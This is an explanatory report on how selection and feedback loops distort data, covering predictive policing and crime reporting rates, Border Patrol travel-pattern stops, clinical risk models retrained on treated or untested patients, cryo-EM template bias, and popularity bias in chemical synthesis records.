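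The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting. Out of every 1,000 residents, 180 had been victims, but only about 23 had told the police. In Kennedy, where a larger share of victims reported, the figures were 130 and about 36. Police records would make Kennedy look more than 50% worse than Usaquén, even though Usaquén had nearly 40% more victims per resident.

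The researchers simulated six years of crime with these rates, trained a model like PredPol's on the reported crimes, and had it choose the 50 cells with the most predicted crime on a grid of one-kilometre squares. The model found only a fifth as many hot spots as there were in Usaquén, and 26% too many in Kennedy. On average, a cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report crimes, needed 2.7 times as much crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model would flag it.

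Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district much closer to the truth, but it often picked the wrong cells. At a reporting rate of 13%, each report counts as nearly eight crimes, so a cell can look much worse than its neighbour just because one more victim happened to call. Fixing this would take a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

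This simulation doesn't contain a collection loop, because the patrols have no effect on who reports. The error comes from residents' decisions about whether to report crime and would be there on the first day. A loop would form if patrols made people more or less willing to report. It is also hard to predict which neighbourhoods the reporting gap will harm. In American research, Akpinar and colleagues found no consistent link between how disadvantaged a neighbourhood is and how often its victims call the police.

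Experienced officers often fail to allow for this, even when they are given the numbers they need. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, gave 182 captains of Colombia's national police pairs of fictitious neighbourhoods and paid them for guessing which had more crime. For example, A might have 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75%, and B might have 100 reports and a rate of 50%. Dividing reports by the reporting rate gives 160 crimes in A and 200 in B.

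The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, and 41% of the time when they needed to adjust for reporting rates. When looking at those rates was free, more than a third did not look at all.

In one version of the experiment, choosing to patrol a city raised its reporting rate in the next round, and one city had a higher average rate from the start. In this version, 37% of the captains fell into a pattern of predicting too much crime in the over-reported city, sending patrols there and receiving still more reports. The experiment shows the human part of the collection loop under controlled conditions, among people who use crime reports in their work. However, the researchers built in the effect of patrols on reporting and have not measured how large it is on real streets.

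They also gave some captains advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates, but on average it did not help. The captains who already made the adjustment followed the advice, and the others overrode it because it contradicted the raw counts. Police could show the same resistance to a corrected forecast of the kind Ensign and colleagues proposed.

### Border Patrol and the drivers it flags

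More recent systems pick out vehicles for police to stop, as well as places to patrol. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, Associated Press, November 2025) describes one such programme. The US Border Patrol collects images from licence plate readers across the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The police find a traffic violation to justify the stop, question the driver and often search the vehicle. Officers call these "whisper stops" because they hide the federal tip.

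A search of this kind has a clear result, and many find nothing. In 2022, deputies in Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott after he drove from Houston to a town near the Mexican border and returned the next day. They held him for more than an hour and found nothing. A deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. The verdict was based on evidence that Schott had not committed the stated traffic violation and that the stop followed a county policy or custom (Putman, 2026, *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*). The jury did not judge the accuracy of the algorithm.

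Nobody outside the government has established whether the system is retrained on the results of stops, including stops that find nothing. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines a suspicious route, and the agency would not discuss how it uses the technology.

Suppose police search 1,000 cars flagged by an algorithm and find contraband in 100. If they send back only the finds, the system will receive 100 confirmations that its patterns work and no failures. Sending back every result would let the system learn that 90% of the searches found no contraband. Even then, nobody would know whether a 10% success rate was better than chance without searching similar cars that the algorithm had not flagged, and those searches would raise legal problems of their own.

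The insiders' estimates are no substitute for such records. The deputy's "nine times out of 10" was a roadside comment, not a measured rate. A former agent in California told the Associated Press that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. The two Border Patrol sectors might have had very different success rates, or people might remember successful stops better than unsuccessful ones.

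There is more evidence of a loop through the people involved. Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies traded tips in a WhatsApp group, and after stops they shared drivers' home addresses and social media profiles. When police stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, in Texas in 2025, agents came to help with the search. So agents sometimes learn what happened to the drivers they flagged, and could revise their idea of a suspicious trip. But the record of these exchanges is poor. The deputy who stopped Schott had deleted the chat from his phone, and another participant set messages to disappear automatically. Police reports often concealed where the tip came from.

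Some results may also count as successes when they shouldn't. The search of Gutierrez Lugo's truck found no contraband, but he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash from his employer's customers, and an officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors never brought charges. If a system learned from arrests, this one would strengthen the pattern that led to the stop.

Gaps in the camera network can also mislead officers. For the American Civil Liberties Union article *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, Stanley (2026) interviewed Grace Knowles, whom an officer stopped during a road trip in 2025 for "suspicious travel patterns". The officer said he was with the FBI, but it isn't clear which programme he was using. According to Knowles, he suspected her of lying about having been in New Orleans because his system showed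 no sightings of her car there, and she satisfied him with a leaflet from a whiskey museum. The lack of sightings could equally have meant that no camera in his system had read her plate.

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed Border Patrol units that look for suspicious financial activity and pass drivers' details to local police. The units came to light after a trooper in Montana stopped Kyle Olson, who was carrying cannabis products, for an obstructed number plate. The government had to disclose the document behind the stop in Olson's criminal case (Uncovered Investigates, *The Highway Tip Sheet*, 2026).

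The public record of these programmes is also a selected sample. Olson's case produced documents because police found something, and Schott's because he sued. When police search a driver and let him go, there is usually no prosecution or lawsuit, and he may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Stanley cites Schott's lawyers as saying that Bexar County did the same to thousands of other drivers. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Senator Ed Markey asked the Border Patrol for details of the plate-reader programme. Ten months later, when 404 Media asked about the financial units, the agency still declined to discuss its data sources, methods or criteria for choosing whom to stop.

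## Clinical testing: diagnoses found only in the patients tested

When police let a driver go without a search, the data clearly lack a record of what was in the car. The same kind of gap is harder to see in medical records. A patient who was never tested for a disease still has a file full of visits, prescriptions and blood pressure readings. The file contains no diagnosis of that disease, so to an engineer building a dataset it looks just like the file of a healthy patient.

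Suppose a hospital uses a model to score patients for the risk of a serious infection. An untested patient can become a healthy one in the data as follows:

1. The model gives the patient a low score.
2. The doctor sees the score and doesn't order a blood culture.
3. Without a positive result, nobody enters a diagnosis code for the infection.
4. Engineers later label every patient with a positive result or a code as 1, and everyone else as 0.
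5. The retrained model learns that patients like this one don't get the infection, and gives the next one a low score.

Engineers building clinical models label untested patients as negative, whereas a bail court's records leave the outcome blank for people in jail. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes this labeling as common practice in models that predict sepsis and infections caught in hospital. Researchers do it because a model trained only on tested patients might be valid only for the small fraction of patients whom doctors test.

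If the test is accurate, then among patients with the same file

recorded rate = share tested × true rate among those tested

The formula for counts and search effort applies here too. If doctors test 30% of these patients and a fifth of those tested have the infection, the recorded rate is 6%. If low scores then lead doctors to test only 15%, the recorded rate falls to 3%. This makes the low scores look justified, even though just as many patients are infected.

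### Cancers that depend on how hard doctors look

This loop existed in medicine long before AI. In 2018 the cancer experts H. Gilbert Welch and Otis Brawley described "scrutiny-dependent" cancers. The harder doctors look for these cancers, the more they find, and more of what they find is harmless. Their main example was prostate cancer, according to PBS's *Too many cancer screens skew how we understand risk factors study says*. Men whose relatives had the disease are more likely to get screening tests, so they have more biopsies and diagnoses.

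Suppose 1,000 men have a family history of prostate cancer and 1,000 don't, and that 100 men in each group have a small tumour that screening would find. If doctors screen 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, they will diagnose about 60 cancers in the first group and 30 in the second. Family history will seem to double the risk, which gives doctors a reason to screen even more men with a family history.

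Welch and Brawley cited a 2016 study which concluded that extra screening had led researchers to overestimate the effect of family history by nearly half, though they did not argue that family history is irrelevant. They made similar arguments about breast and thyroid cancer. Women in the richest and best-educated fifth of neighbourhoods are twice as likely to receive a breast cancer diagnosis. The US government and others spent tens of millions of dollars looking for a cause of apparent hot spots in wealthy areas, but the studies found no link with hazardous waste or pesticides. American women are about three times as likely as men to receive a diagnosis of thyroid cancer, but the two sexes die of it at almost the same rate. Cancer Health's *Screening rates can skew perception cancer risk* gives melanoma and lung cancer as further examples, and reports a warning from Welch and Brawley that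 new genetic tests could make the diagnosis of more cancers depend on how closely people are examined.

Their remedy was to study risk factors for dying of a cancer instead of for being diagnosed with it. Deaths depend much less on who gets tested, but they are not a perfect measure of risk. If screening saved many lives, a group with more dangerous tumours and more screening could have the same death rate as everyone else. For thyroid cancer, this seems unlikely to be the main explanation. PBS reports that when countries start screening programmes, diagnoses rise sharply without a matching rise in deaths, as one would expect if most of the extra tumours were harmless.

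### Heart attacks in patients nobody tested

A blocked heart artery often causes symptoms within weeks, unlike a slow tumour, which may never cause any. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used this fact to study patients whom emergency doctors had not tested for a heart attack. Their data covered 246,265 visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. After 2.9% of visits, doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries to look for a blockage. Of the patients tested, 14.6% went on to have a stent or heart surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive test.

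Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict positive tests from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived. Doctors never saw its predictions. The researchers used them afterwards to sort patients by risk and check what had happened to each group.

Over-testing was easier to establish, because tested patients have results. On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which looks like good value by American standards. But among the 20% of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, it cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved. Overall, 62% of the tests exceeded the common limit of $150,000 per year of life saved.

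Under-testing was harder to show. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest risk band, but they may have had good reasons not to test the rest. The data used to check the model contained 266 positive tests. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would produce 2,738 more, which the researchers considered implausible. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, including all the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested.

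A model that learns only from tested patients will exaggerate the risk of the others, and a model that counts the others as healthy will understate it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer avoided both errors by checking whether untested patients died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage in the next 30 days, rather than guessing their test results. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients. In the highest of ten risk bands, which held only 0.15% of untested patients, the rate was 15.6%, and 3.3% died. The rate was clearly above the 2% threshold in the top four bands, which together held 6.9% of untested patients.

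A doctor who suspects a heart attack will order an ECG even for a frail patient, because it is cheap and harmless. Among untested patients in the top quarter of predicted risk who did not get an ECG, 4.3% had an adverse event. It appears that nobody had suspected a heart problem in these patients, rather than that doctors had recognised the danger and decided they were too frail for treatment.

The study also compared shifts, because some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others and patients could not choose their team. For patients as a whole, arriving during a high-testing shift made no clear difference to survival. For high-risk patients, it reduced the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This is the strongest evidence that the missing tests mattered, although it doesn't cover patients whom no team would have tested. The number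 of worthwhile tests that doctors failed to order is also very uncertain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated it at between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number doctors did order.

Bail researchers have no equivalent of these 30-day outcomes, because a person in jail can't miss a hearing. Hospitals do have them, but apart from deaths, the researchers could count an event only if the patient came back to the same hospital system. Doctors can miss the same events. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, and a collection loop could help to explain why. A doctor who tests people with chest pain will find heart attacks among them, but may never hear about the patient with nausea who went home and collapsed a week later.

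### When one group of patients gets fewer tests

If doctors test one group less than another, labelling untested patients as healthy can make the group with more disease look healthier. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in group A have a disease, compared with 100 of 1,000 in group B. Doctors test 40% of A and 90% of B, without regard to who is ill. The records will show 80 cases in A and 90 in B, so a model that can tell the groups apart, perhaps from their postcodes, will give B higher risk scores. If the hospital then gives 1,000 tests to the patients with the highest scores, all of them will go to B. The next dataset will show 100 cases in B and none in A, even though 200 people in A are ill.

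Chang and colleagues worked out when unequal testing does this kind of damage. They measured a model's performance by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unequal testing creates no gap in AUC between the groups if they have the same mix of files and the same risk for any given file, because the model then can't distinguish them. When the groups differ in their mix of files, the effect depends on which group is tested less. In simulations, the gap grew as doctors tested fewer of the higher-risk group, but it never exceeded 0.01 when they tested fewer of the lower-risk group.

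The gap stayed small even when doctors were missing nearly every case in the lower-risk group, so a hospital that checked only whether its model ranked patients equally well in both groups would find nothing wrong.

These results come from simulated patients with perfect tests. To see whether testing rates differ in practice, Chang and colleagues examined about 418,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a set of Boston hospital records that researchers often use to train medical models. Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove undertesting, since the two groups may have come to hospital with different problems.

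### Scores that change testing and scores that change treatment

A risk score can raise or lower the number of cases recorded in the next dataset. It can lead doctors to test more of the patients it flags, which adds recorded cases, and to treat those patients early, which prevents some cases from occurring.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same high-risk file, and 100 of them will develop an infection without early treatment. The table assumes that doctors randomly choose whom to test and that early treatment prevents half the infections among patients who receive it.

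| What doctors do with the score | Share tested | Infections | Infections recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Test more | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Treat early | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| Test more and treat early | 80% | 50 | 40 |

If doctors only test more, retraining raises these patients' scores and the model appears to have been right. Retraining lowers the scores if doctors only treat early, and the model appears to have raised false alarms. If they do both, the hospital still records 40 infections, as it did before anyone used the score, because doctors have doubled the testing and halved the infections. The number of recorded cases is therefore a poor guide to the model's effect unless the hospital also knows whom doctors tested and treated because of the score.

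### Retraining after treatment has worked

Most research on retraining clinical models concerns treatment. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated retraining with the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They first trained a model to predict deaths. To simulate doctors using the model, they took a chosen share of the deaths it had correctly predicted and changed those records to show that the patient had survived. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

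The preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) gives details of the simulation. In the Boston data, the researchers set the model to catch 90% of deaths, which gave it a specificity (the share of survivors it correctly cleared) of 44%. After one retraining, with treatment preventing only 5% of the predicted deaths, specificity fell to 27%. That relative drop of about 39% is the upper end of the published range of 9% to 39% for a single retraining.

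That is a surprisingly large effect for so few altered records, and a second assumption may account for some of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model had cleared, and changed 1% of those patients from survivors to deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. The model catches 90 of them, and treatment saves four or five. The model also clears about 396 survivors, and neglect kills about four. So neglect alters roughly as many records as treatment does, and it adds deaths among patients who looked safe. To still catch 90% of deaths, the model then has to flag many more people. Consistent with this, most of the damage appeared even when treatment prevented only 5% of predicted deaths. Averaged over repeated retraining, the share of survivors cleared fell from 60% to 48% at that rate, and to 41% when treatment prevented half.

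The simulation also showed that one model can spoil the data used to train another. Kidney injury often precedes death in intensive care, so a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When Vaid and colleagues trained a new model on those records to predict deaths, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, even though no model had been retrained.

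They tried two remedies, and neither fully restored performance. One was to give the new model a record of which patients had received care because of a prediction. The other was to drop those patients from the training data, which leaves few outcomes for the people the old model rated most at risk and so recreates the bail court's problem.

Retraining can also lead doctors to stop a treatment because it lowered the recorded risk. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of a heart attack without a drug and 10% with it, and doctors prescribe the drug to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. The first model correctly predicts 30%, so doctors prescribe the drug and 10% of the patients have heart attacks. The retrained model predicts 10%, so doctors stop prescribing the drug, the rate returns to 30%, and the next model predicts 30% again. No prediction is stable, because any prediction above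 20% leads to a rate of 10% and any prediction below 20% leads to a rate of 30%. If doctors instead prescribed the drug above a predicted risk of 5%, retraining would settle at 10% and the patients would keep getting the drug.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses the general problem of replacing a risk score that already guides treatment. The new score estimates a patient's risk given the care that the old score prompted, but doctors are likely to read it as the risk if they do nothing.

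### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A false alarm can cause the death it predicts if doctors respond by giving up on the patient. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care patients from an early version of MIMIC-IV. Each time before retraining the model, they changed the recorded outcome to death for every survivor whose doctor had believed a false alarm.

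When doctors always trusted the model, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged began at 20% and rose with every update. The AUC hardly changed, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking stayed much the same even as more and more survivors crossed the cut-off for an alarm. The problem was worse if engineers retrained the model only on recent data, and much milder if doctors were sceptical. Full trust is a worst case, since the simulation assumes that every patient whose doctor believes a false alarm will die.

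For machine learning systems in general, Sculley and colleagues had suggested breaking loops like this one by adding randomness to the model's decisions. Adam and colleagues doubted that this would work in a hospital, because doctors would stop trusting a model that treated two similar patients differently.

A model can also harm patients even when its predictions are accurate at first. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give a hypothetical example in which a hospital wants to reduce radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer, so it treats only those with the longest survival predicted by a model. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they have the worst outlook, even though their tumours respond best to radiation.

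An invented example shows why nobody might notice. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of patients with slow and fast tumours. It used to treat them all, but now treats only those whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 60%.

| Tumour | Model's prediction | Survival before, with everyone treated | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

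The new policy halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, from 50% to 25%, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.73 because survival in the two groups now differs more. A calibration check, which compares predicted chances with observed rates, would reveal the drop, but an engineer who saw it might simply retrain the model. The retrained model would correctly predict 70% survival for one group and 25% for the other. The hospital would then continue to withhold radiotherapy from the same patients, some of whom would die unnecessarily, and further retraining would not change the predictions.

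Van Amsterdam and colleagues use the same reasoning to reach a more general result. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, it has not changed patients' outcomes, so it was useless for that purpose. A good model should often become less accurate once the hospital uses it. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of them will have the predicted outcome and the AUC will fall. If the hospital used to treat everybody and now treats only high-risk patients, a fall in AUC is a bad sign, because it means low-risk patients are doing worse without treatment. These rules come from a simplified setting in which the model considers one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Even there, nobody can interpret a change in accuracy without knowing whom the hospital treated before. A hospital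 can test directly whether using the model helps patients by comparing their outcomes under the old and new policies, ideally in a randomised trial.

### Alerts in a Toronto hospital

The size of these effects in practice depends on how often an alert changes what happens to a patient. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) measured this at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since October 2020, the hospital has used a model called CHARTwatch to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying clinicians and reviewing the patients' charts.

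Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Those who agreed were more likely to act. Clinicians could respond by ordering investigations as well as starting treatment, so the alerts could have changed both testing and outcomes. The study estimated only the effect of prevented outcomes. The researchers simulated different rates at which alerts averted the outcome, and a rate of about 10% best matched the hospital's experience.

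They then simulated retraining at that rate. Each round lowered the model's AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over successive rounds. Vaid and colleagues found a fall of 9.5% after one retraining, with only half the rate of prevented outcomes. The assumption about neglected patients may explain some of the difference, and the two studies also predicted different outcomes in different kinds of ward. The Toronto estimate has the advantage of using real alerts, but it relies on 100 of them from one hospital, and on judgments about what would have happened to a patient without an alert.

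Colacci and colleagues suggest that it may help to remove potentially affected patients, meaning those who had an alert and did not deteriorate, before retraining. This removes patients whose alert prevented deterioration, but it also removes every false alarm. The only patients with alerts left in the data are those who deteriorated, so a model trained on these data could overestimate the risk for the kinds of patient it already flags.

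A model's predictions can also get worse if nobody updates it. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on past emergency department records, so its predictions could not have affected anyone's care. Between 2018 and 2023, a version retrained every six months had an average AUC of 0.893, compared with 0.875 for a version that was never updated. Most of the decline in the version without updates happened between 2020 and 2022.

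Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) likewise say that clinical models need updating when their training data go out of date, but warn that updates may introduce new risks. Even if a hospital never retrains a model, it keeps the records of the patients whose tests and treatments the model influenced, and developers may train the next model on those records.

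## Scientific sampling: models that help choose the next measurement

Hospitals lack results for patients whom doctors didn't test. Scientists can have a similar gap even when an instrument has recorded everything in front of it, because they still choose which parts of the recording to use. In cryo-electron microscopy, software often makes this choice by looking for whatever resembles the molecule scientists expect to find. In controlled experiments, this method has produced detailed pictures of molecules from images that contained only noise.

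Cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, reveals the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A biologist freezes a thin film of water containing many copies of a molecule and photographs it with an electron microscope. One photograph may show hundreds of copies, each facing a different way, and the noise often makes a single copy barely visible. Software turns the photographs into a structure in four steps:

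1. It selects small patches that seem to contain a copy of the molecule. Biologists call this particle picking.
2. It shifts and rotates the patches to line them up, and groups those that show the molecule from the same side.
3. It averages each group, which cancels out much of the noise.
4. It combines the averages into a three-dimensional structure.

For the first step, biologists can give the software a template, such as pictures of a related molecule whose structure they know. The software scans each photograph and keeps the patches that match the template well enough. If the biologists use averages of these patches as templates for another round of picking, they complete a collection loop.

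### How averaging noise can reproduce a template

The template x is a list of pixel values, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. To score a patch y, the software multiplies each pixel of y by the matching pixel of x and adds up the results. It keeps the patch if the score is at least a threshold T.

Suppose the photographs are pure noise, with each pixel drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then follow the same bell curve. With T = 4, only about one patch in 32,000 passes. But a photograph 2,048 pixels on each side has about four million positions, so on average more than a hundred pass by chance.

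Every patch consists of two parts:

y = (score × x) + remainder

The remainder is whatever has no effect on the score. Since the software ignores it when choosing patches, it is as random in the selected patches as in all the others, and it averages out to zero. The scores don't average out, because the software kept only the high ones. So with enough patches,

average of selected patches ≈ average score of selected patches × x

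With T = 4, the average selected score is about 4.2, and the average patch is the template multiplied by 4.2.

This is too faint to notice in a single patch. If patches are 36 pixels square, the template contributes about 0.12 to a typical pixel, roughly an eighth of the noise. Averaging 10,000 patches cuts the noise to 0.01 but leaves the template at 0.12, so the template becomes easy to see. With 100,000 patches the noise falls to 0.003, so more data makes the false picture sharper. Patches chosen at random would average to a uniform grey.

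*Structure from Noise* (Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If the software uses several templates and then sorts the selected patches into groups, the group averages converge on scaled versions of the templates as first the number of patches and then the threshold increases. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, as it usually is in real images, each average converges on a distorted version of its template.

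They also ran the experiment with RELION, a widely used cryo-EM program. They picked 200,000 patches from 1,000 images of pure noise, using templates of either an enzyme or a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. RELION sorted the patches without access to the templates, yet its averages closely resembled whichever molecule they had used as the template.

Lining up images can create a similar illusion without any selection. Suppose scientists believe every image contains a known picture in an unknown position. They shift each image to where it best matches the picture, then average them all. Even pure noise has a position where it matches best, and averaging adds up these chance matches. Cryo-EM researchers call this "Einstein from noise". *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the biologist Helen Saibil, reprints a 2009 demonstration by Maxim Shatsky and colleagues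 in which Einstein's face appears from 1,000 images of random noise.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, explained that the face is recognisable because the average takes on the template's Fourier phases, which determine where the edges and outlines in a picture fall. Averaging ten times as many images cuts the squared error in those phases by a factor of ten. The average may not copy the template exactly, but selecting images by their match to the template can reproduce it.

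Even when the data contain a weak real signal, the template can determine nearly all of the average. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, studied a simplified model of alignment and found that, under certain conditions, a signal's effect on the average shrinks at least as fast as the square of its strength. Making a weak signal ten times weaker can therefore reduce its effect a hundredfold.

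### Picking real molecules with the wrong template

Real photographs usually contain some molecules. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory simulated images that each held 200 copies of the enzyme, with noise that had 25 times the variance of the signal. Template matching picked about 350 patches per image, so at least 150 of them were false. They used templates of the enzyme in one test and of the ribosome in another. They also trained Topaz, a popular neural network for particle picking, on examples of one molecule or the other.

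| How the software picked images of the enzyme | Correlation with the true structure | Finest reliable detail, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Templates of the enzyme | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| Templates of the ribosome | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Topaz trained on the enzyme | 0.24 | 6.8 |
| Topaz trained on the ribosome | 0.08 | 17.1 |

The ribosome templates led to a hybrid of the two molecules. Topaz did not use explicit templates, but after training on the ribosome it also picked patches that produced ribosome-like features. A neural network can therefore carry a bias from its training data into the next dataset, even when nobody specifies what to look for.

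The researchers chose two very different molecules so the error would be easy to see. A template that is almost right could be more dangerous, because the false details would look plausible. However, all their images were simulated, and real ones contain ice of uneven thickness, contamination and other features that the theory leaves out.

### The 2013 dispute over an HIV protein

The best-known dispute about this problem concerned the spike that HIV uses to enter human cells, a potential target for vaccines. *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012) described the spike as a cage with an empty space in the middle, at a resolution of about 11 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a smaller figure means finer detail). In 2013, Youdong Mao and colleagues published a structure at about 6 ångströms in *Molecular architecture of the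 uncleaved HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer*.

Three critical comments followed in the same journal. Richard Henderson, one of the founders of cryo-EM, wrote *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy: Einstein from noise*, and Marin van Heel wrote *Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise*. Sriram Subramaniam, whose own group was working on the spike, wrote the third. According to the 2024 paper on *Einstein from Noise*, the main question was whether the images contained biological data or only noise. Mao and two colleagues published a reply defending the validity of their structures.

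In October 2013, three papers from two groups presented similar structures that counted against the empty space, as The Scientist reported. One was a cryo-EM structure from Subramaniam's group, also at about 6 ångströms. According to its abstract, which Proteopedia reproduces, the spike has three helices at its core. Another used X-ray crystallography, which doesn't involve particle picking and so can't be affected by mistakes in that step.

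The comparison was imperfect because the groups had studied different forms of the spike, and different forms of a protein can have different shapes. Mao's group had studied the spike with nothing attached, before the cell cuts its precursor protein into two kinds of subunit, while Subramaniam's group had studied a spike with an antibody attached. Still, the agreement between the October papers made it harder to defend a large hole at the centre. The later papers are stronger evidence that the structure was wrong than that the images were pure noise, because researchers can also get a wrong structure from images of real molecules.

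### Checks on a structure

In *Semi-automated selection of cryo-EM particles in RELION-1.3*, Scheres (2015) introduced RELION's own template-based picking, cited the HIV dispute, and called template bias "a potentially dangerous pitfall". Cryo-EM researchers now have several ways to check for this bias.

A standard test divides the patches into two halves, builds a structure from each and compares them. If the software has mistaken random noise for fine detail, the details in the two halves should disagree. But the test can't catch a biased picker, because the picker has already selected both halves in the same way. When Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory applied the test to pure noise, the halves agreed well if the patches were picked by template or by the standard version of Topaz, but hardly at all if they were picked at random. The researchers had lowered Topaz's threshold for accepting a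 patch from the usual 50% chance of containing a molecule to 25%, as users sometimes do with difficult images. A review, *Emerging Themes in CryoEM*, likewise warns that false picks can lead to "wrong but very reproducible structures".

Biologists can limit what a template contributes by blurring it before using it to pick particles. *Locating macromolecular assemblies in cells by 2D template matching with cisTEM* describes removing all details finer than about 20 ångströms. If finer details then appear in the structure and match what biologists know about proteins, those details did not come from the template. But noise can still reproduce the blurred template, so the overall shape may be wrong.

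Some newer methods need a sharp template to find molecules. Biologists using these methods can check the resulting structure for a known feature that the template lacks. For example, they might delete one part of a ribosome from the template and use the rest to pick patches. If the patches contain real ribosomes, the missing part should reappear when the software averages them, whereas averaging noise that happens to match the incomplete template should not produce it.

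Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, proposed a test for a later stage of the process. Researchers replace the fine detail in their images with noise, then repeat the analysis. Any fine detail in the new structure must be false, and the amount of it indicates how much of the original detail to distrust. The test starts with patches that the software has already picked, so it can't show that the software picked them correctly.

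Biologists can also pick particles without a template, using software that looks for any blob of about the right size. *Shotgun EM of mycobacterial protein complexes during stationary phase stress* used this method partly to avoid finding its own templates in noise. It also avoided picking by hand because, in the laboratory's experience, people favour recognisable, symmetrical particles. Blob detectors are themselves biased towards round shapes, and they may fail when images are very noisy.

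Requiring a closer match only partly solves the problem. A higher threshold lets fewer noise patches through, but those that pass resemble the template more. In pure noise, the average selected score is about 3.3 at T = 3 and 4.2 at T = 4. A strict threshold works well only if the photographs contain enough real molecules to outnumber the noise patches that pass.

### Popular reagents in the chemical record

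Cryo-EM researchers can go back to their photographs and examine the patches that the software rejected, but chemists have no data to go back to for a reaction that nobody ran. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues studied how chemists' habits affect which reactions enter the record. One of the researchers, computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, had also worked on the urn model of policing.

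They studied a family of crystals called amine-templated metal oxides. To make one, a chemist heats metal compounds in water under pressure with an amine, an organic molecule that acts as a template by helping to determine the crystal's structure. Many amines are available, but 17% of those in the published record appeared in 79% of the reported compounds. This kind of distribution arises when people copy each other's choices. In unpublished laboratory notebooks, chemists' choices of reaction conditions were similarly concentrated.

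To test whether popular amines work better, the team ran 548 experiments with randomly generated choices. They found no correlation between an amine's popularity and the success of the reaction, and popular reaction conditions had no advantage either.

Chemists can't learn this from the published record alone, because it mostly lists successes. If they try one amine nine times as often as another that works equally well, they will report about nine times as many crystals made with it, which gives the next chemist an apparent reason to choose it. As in the satellite example, the difference comes entirely from search effort, and the failed reactions that would show this stay unpublished in lab notebooks.

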